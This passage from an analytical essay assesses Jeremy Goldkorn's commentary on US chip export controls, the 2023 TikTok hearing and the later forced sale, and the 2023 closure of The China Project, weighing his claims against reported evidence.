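Critics answer that the controls are creating the Chinese chip industry they were meant to prevent. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips when they could order from Nvidia. Without Nvidia, they turn to domestic suppliers, whose products improve with the added revenue and feedback. Signs of this appeared in phones within a year. Dan Hutcheson of the analysis firm TechInsights told The China Project, in *Huawei's made-in-China smartphone has Washington scratching its head* (2023), that the Mate 60 Pro had roughly 50 percent more Chinese components than earlier Huawei phones. Huawei had also set up an investment arm in 2019, and its stakes in dozens of suppliers gave it priority over their other customers.

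Huawei's important product for AI is its Ascend series of chips. In 2025 it was selling a system that connects 384 of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that this system had more total computing power than Nvidia's leading 72-chip system but used nearly four times as much electricity. This supports what Ren had told the People's Daily, and Goldkorn was right to take him seriously.

Linking many chips requires a large supply of them, however. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than the millions Nvidia makes. TechInsights had also found a processor made by TSMC in one of the Ascend models, so some of China's apparent self-sufficiency came from foreign chips that got past the controls. Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* described the rules as a powerful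 brake on China's most advanced chipmaking, even as the country built large capacity for the older kinds of chip used in cars and appliances. The rules seem to have slowed China's chip production much more than its progress on AI models, a distinction Goldkorn doesn't make in his comment.

American policy has meanwhile become harder to defend on national security grounds. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, and in July it reversed the ban. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for it case by case. Taking a share of the revenue doesn't reduce any risk the chips pose to national security. The H200 decision fits Goldkorn's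 complaint about "unprincipled grifters", which he had made a month earlier about the administration in general.

Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 once it was available to them again. Supporters of controls can fairly say that China wants to replace American chips whatever Washington does, and critics can fairly say that Washington convinced Beijing it had to.

### The risk of conflict

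The other serious objection is that the controls give Beijing less to lose from a war over Taiwan. As long as Chinese companies depend on TSMC's factories, a war that destroyed those factories would also hurt China, but the controls cut China off from TSMC's best products. The argument is plausible, but chips are probably a minor consideration for a leadership that regards Taiwan as its own territory, and China still buys many less advanced chips from the island.

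So far China has retaliated economically. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and of rare earths in 2025. The rare earth restrictions frightened American manufacturers enough to help bring about a trade truce that autumn. Goldkorn's note of 3 October 2022 holds up reasonably well. The relationship kept worsening for most of the next three years, and the invasion his readers kept asking about did not happen.

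## The TikTok hearing and the closure of The China Project, 2023

On 15 March 2023 TikTok announced that the White House had rejected its latest security proposal and was threatening a ban unless the app's Chinese owners sold it. The administration had no clear legal power to impose one, because the exemption for "informational materials" that had defeated Trump's 2020 ban still applied. Congress was considering several ways around the exemption.

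### The bills before Congress

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced the DATA Act on 24 February. As Sherman (2023) explains in *Two New Bills on TikTok and Beyond*, it would have declared that "sensitive personal data" was not informational material, so that a president could block its transfer to China. Sherman saw that the two would be hard to separate, since a video in which a user describes an illness is arguably both health data and information. The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 24 votes to 16, with every Democrat against it.

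Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, introduced the bipartisan RESTRICT Act on 7 March with ten colleagues. Jake Sullivan endorsed it the same day. The bill, which did not name TikTok, would have had the commerce secretary review communications products and services linked to China and five other "foreign adversaries" if they had at least a million American users or buyers. The secretary would then have chosen between a ban and milder remedies. Sherman preferred this bill, partly because it encouraged the government to publish declassified evidence for its decisions. But he called one of its categories of risk, which included foreign attempts to steer American policy, "potentially boundless".

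### Goldkorn's note on the hearing

TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 March. He argued that a sale would put no new limits on what happened to Americans' data. Instead, he offered Project Texas, a plan to keep that data on servers owned by Oracle, an American company that would also vet changes to TikTok's software and algorithm. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called the plan "simply not acceptable", according to Platformer's *How TikTok failed to make the case for itself*.

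Goldkorn's *Editor's note for March 23, 2023* has five short paragraphs. The first three mostly report the words of the committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers. She said that ByteDance was "beholden to the CCP" and that TikTok targeted children, and she did not believe Chew's assurances. Goldkorn neither disputed nor endorsed this, though he mocked the committee's "bipartisanly hostile ears". He gave his own judgment in the fourth paragraph, writing that some questioners had "voiced valid concerns" but that many plainly did "not understand how the internet works" and had no idea what was on their own teenagers' minds. He ended by suggesting that TikTok users "should perhaps start making other plans".

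He did not specify which concerns he thought valid or who had shown such ignorance. One example may have been Richard Hudson, a Republican from North Carolina, who asked Chew whether TikTok accessed the home Wi-Fi network, as any app does on a phone connected to one.

In the note, Goldkorn criticizes the questioners' competence but gives no opinion on a ban or a sale. The last line is a hedged forecast of what Washington would do. Other writers had an equally low opinion of the proceedings without siding with TikTok, and Goldkorn's note is compatible with their views. Platformer described lawmakers pummelling Chew over problems "both real and fictional", but concluded that the company had brought much of its trouble on itself. Munger (2023), in *The United States Should Ban TikTok*, dismissed Trump's 2020 order as hasty but still argued for a ban.

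His other notes from 2023 add little. *Editor's note for January 12, 2023* recommends a Sinica interview with a colleague about what people get wrong about TikTok. The colleague had been running the company's TikTok channel, so the company had a small practical interest in the app's survival. *Editor's note for May 23, 2023* relays the Chinese foreign ministry's complaint that Washington was presuming TikTok's guilt, but Nadya Yeh wrote that note while Goldkorn was away.

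Goldkorn had been more critical in 2020, when he warned of a "grim convergence" between the two countries and called the administration's efforts "rushed". By 2023 the security review was years old and Congress was holding hearings, so "rushed" no longer applied. The warning about convergence still did, since the government was again threatening to close a platform because of who owned it, but he did not repeat it. He may have changed his mind, or he may have had nothing to add in such a short note. The evidence against ByteDance had also grown since 2020, and some of it concerned spying on journalists.

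### What his criticism leaves standing

Legislators can be right that the Chinese government has power over ByteDance even if they misunderstand Wi-Fi. *Hearing on "TikTok"* (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2023), a staff memo for the committee's members, contained better evidence than many of the questions at the hearing suggested. In leaked recordings of company meetings, TikTok employees said colleagues in China had full access to American users' data, contrary to the company's public statements. ByteDance employees had also used journalists' data to look for the sources of leaks, and ByteDance blamed its security team for overreaching.

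In *Will TikTok die on this Hill?*, another article by Yeh for The China Project, Lizhi Liu, a political economist at Georgetown, described the underlying difficulty as a commitment problem. TikTok can promise never to give the Chinese government its users' data, but it can't make the promise credible, because few institutions in China restrain the government from demanding the data later. Project Texas was an attempt to solve this by making it physically difficult to comply with such a demand. The Democratic staff objected that it had exceptions for business data and public data, so some information would still leave the United States. On the day of the hearing, Beijing announced that it would firmly oppose a forced sale. This weakened Chew's case further, because the Chinese government's expectation of a say in who owned TikTok was hard to reconcile with his claims about the company's independence.

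The evidence on propaganda was weaker. Former employees alleged that ByteDance had made them promote pro-China content on TopBuzz, a defunct American news app. ByteDance denied this. Accounts linked to China's state broadcaster had disparaged American politicians on TikTok before the 2022 elections, but a state broadcaster can open accounts on any platform. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, *TikTok*, noted that neither the administration nor Congress had presented public evidence of the Party misusing the app's data or its algorithm. The case against TikTok therefore depended mainly on what Beijing might do in a crisis. That is a reasonable basis for security policy, but only a serious risk should justify closing an app that 150 million Americans used.

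Goldkorn's criticism weakens the argument about children most. More than two-thirds of American teenagers used TikTok in 2022. The memo cited research linking heavy use of social media to depression, but presented this as a problem with social media generally. An American owner would have the same commercial reasons to keep teenagers watching, so changing the owner would do little for them.

### The 2024 law and the new owners

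The RESTRICT Act "went nowhere", according to ChinaTalk's *TikTok Ban*. In March 2024 Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House's China committee, introduced a narrower bill that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores. It passed out of committee 50 to 0. That April, Biden signed a version that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok.

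The law treats an app as foreign-controlled if owners from an adversary country hold at least 20 percent of it. In a ChinaFile (2024) discussion of the House bill, the legal scholar Julian Ku defended this threshold as an extension of American limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters, which go back to 1912. Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, replied in effect that ownership is a poor measure of control, because a company can be free of Beijing's influence even if Chinese investors profit from it, and one with American owners can still be compromised. Kuo, in a contribution that Goldkorn did not sign, called the bill self-harm committed in a moral panic.

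On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, as Noahpinion's *TikTok is just the beginning* noted. The Court accepted the danger to Americans' data, the better-documented of the two security concerns, as sufficient grounds and did not rely on the fear of propaganda. TikTok was briefly unavailable in the United States that weekend. It returned after Trump promised not to enforce the ban, and he then postponed enforcement several times while he looked for a buyer.

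After a telephone call with Xi Jinping on 19 September 2025, Trump thanked him for approving a TikTok deal. Goldkorn checked the Chinese account of the call and found no approval in it. "There is no deal, there is merely the agreement to be cooperative", he wrote in The China Week's *There is no TikTok deal, no matter what Trump says*. A week later Trump signed an order approving a sale. Goldkorn wrote in *'Xinjiang policy is correct, scientific, and effective' — Xi* that if he were deciding for Beijing he would "just keep stringing Trump along", collecting concessions and putting nothing in writing. He added that the research firm Trivium expected the deal to go through on terms that favoured Beijing.

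Trivium was right that the deal would go through. On 22 January 2026 TikTok announced a joint venture to run its American business, according to Fortune's *American TikTok is here* (2026). Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 percent. ByteDance keeps just under 20 percent (Fortune, 2026), barely below the legal threshold. Goldkorn had advised users in 2023 to make other plans, but they lost access to the app for less than a day.

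It is unclear whether the sale dealt with the "valid concerns". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, objected that the venture licenses its algorithm from ByteDance and that Beijing could still influence what Americans see. The venture has promised to retrain the algorithm on American data, which may reduce that risk but not remove it. Lin (2026), a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, worried about the new owners instead. He recalled Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, asking in 2013 who had ever heard of the government misusing such information. In his comments that September, Goldkorn discussed who had the stronger bargaining position but gave no opinion on whether Washington should have forced a sale.

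### The accusations and the closure

The China Project announced on 6 November 2023 that it was closing. Goldkorn signed the statement, *Some sad news*, with Kuo, the chief executive Bob Guterma and the founder Anla Cheng. They wrote that people in both countries had often accused the company of secretly working for the other country's government. Defending itself had cost the company "enormous" legal fees and, "far worse", made it harder to find investors, advertisers and sponsors. That week they had learned that money they were counting on would not arrive.

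In the United States, the accusers included a former employee who made a sworn declaration to Congress. The declaration deserves more weight than abuse on social media because the witness had worked inside the company and could be punished for lying under oath. But one person's interpretation of editorial decisions, even a sworn one, doesn't prove that a foreign government directed them. Goldkorn had already dismissed the charge of secretly serving the Party as nonsense in October 2022, and The China Project's closing statement attributed the attacks to "various interested parties" with political motives.

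A publication that needs sponsors and investors with business in China may soften its coverage to keep them, even without any instruction from Beijing. Goldkorn's notes are good evidence that the company's coverage was not generally soft, since an outlet trying to please the Party would be unlikely to let its editor mock Xi's collected speeches, but they don't show how the company handled every article it commissioned or declined. No American authority is known to have found that the company acted for Beijing.

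Wang, Han and Patrick reported in *US media outlet The China Project to close over lack of funds* that both American "China hawks" and a nationalist Chinese tabloid had targeted the company. Goldkorn can fairly cite the episode as evidence that suspicion in Washington can hurt a publication that criticizes Beijing every week. It is weaker evidence that Washington closed the company, because the statement gives no figure for the legal costs and does not identify the funder whose money fell through or explain why it did.

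The company's finances may also explain its closure. It was publishing more than 1,800 articles a year, with contributions from 235 writers, according to *'The China Project' media shuts, blaming 'politically-motivated attacks'* (Hale, 2023). After seven years, its subscriptions were growing but did not cover its costs, and its founders called the media business precarious. The accusations probably weakened an already fragile company, but it is unclear how long it would have lasted without them.

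The affair gave Goldkorn a personal stake. The accusations were already public when he mocked the committee in March 2023, so he was writing about Congress as the editor of a company under suspicion there. He also had reason to sympathise with anyone trying to prove that they were not working for Beijing, although ByteDance is based in Beijing and The China Project was in New York. But he had warned against the demonization of Chinese people in 2019 and against techno-nationalism in 2020, so the accusations can't be the source of those views. The accusations give more reason to be cautious about what he has written since he lost the company. The Sinica Podcast notes to his November 2025 conversation with Kuo list "distance from The China Project" as part of his change of mood about China, which suggests that the job had affected his outlook.

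### Technology policy since the closure

Goldkorn went on to edit for ChinaFile and by early 2025 was trying out The China Week. His plainest statement on American technology restrictions appeared there on 27 August 2025, in *China is bullish on stock market and AI chips*, and went further than his comment on Huawei two months before. DeepSeek had just announced that its new model was designed for soon-to-be-available Chinese chips, and shares in Chinese chipmakers had soared. Goldkorn wrote that China still had a long way to go, but that the direction was clear and made "U.S. attempts to cut China off from advanced tech seem increasingly futile". Later in the issue, he predicted of Trump's threat to withhold aircraft parts that "as with chips, the leverage will not last long".

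The share prices are weak evidence for this, since investors in Chinese chipmakers can profit from a protected market while the country's AI developers can't get enough chips. DeepSeek's announcement is better evidence, though it did not increase the limited supply of Chinese-made chips.

How right he was also depends on what the controls are for. In the same passage he quoted John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House's China committee, who wanted an "ever-widening gap" in computing power between the two countries. "Futile" seems a fair description if the goal is to shut China out of advanced technology for good. But if the goal is to keep China's supply of chips well below America's for some years, the controls were still working when Goldkorn wrote, and he came close to admitting this when he conceded that there was a long way to go. He was judging whether the policy could succeed,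 and did not say that Washington was wrong to want it to.

Goldkorn thought Beijing was planning further ahead. In *The emperor's new deal and the chairman's new tech plan*, he covered Trump and Xi's meeting in South Korea on 30 October 2025 alongside China's programme for technological self-reliance, under the heading "A man without a plan and a man with a plan".
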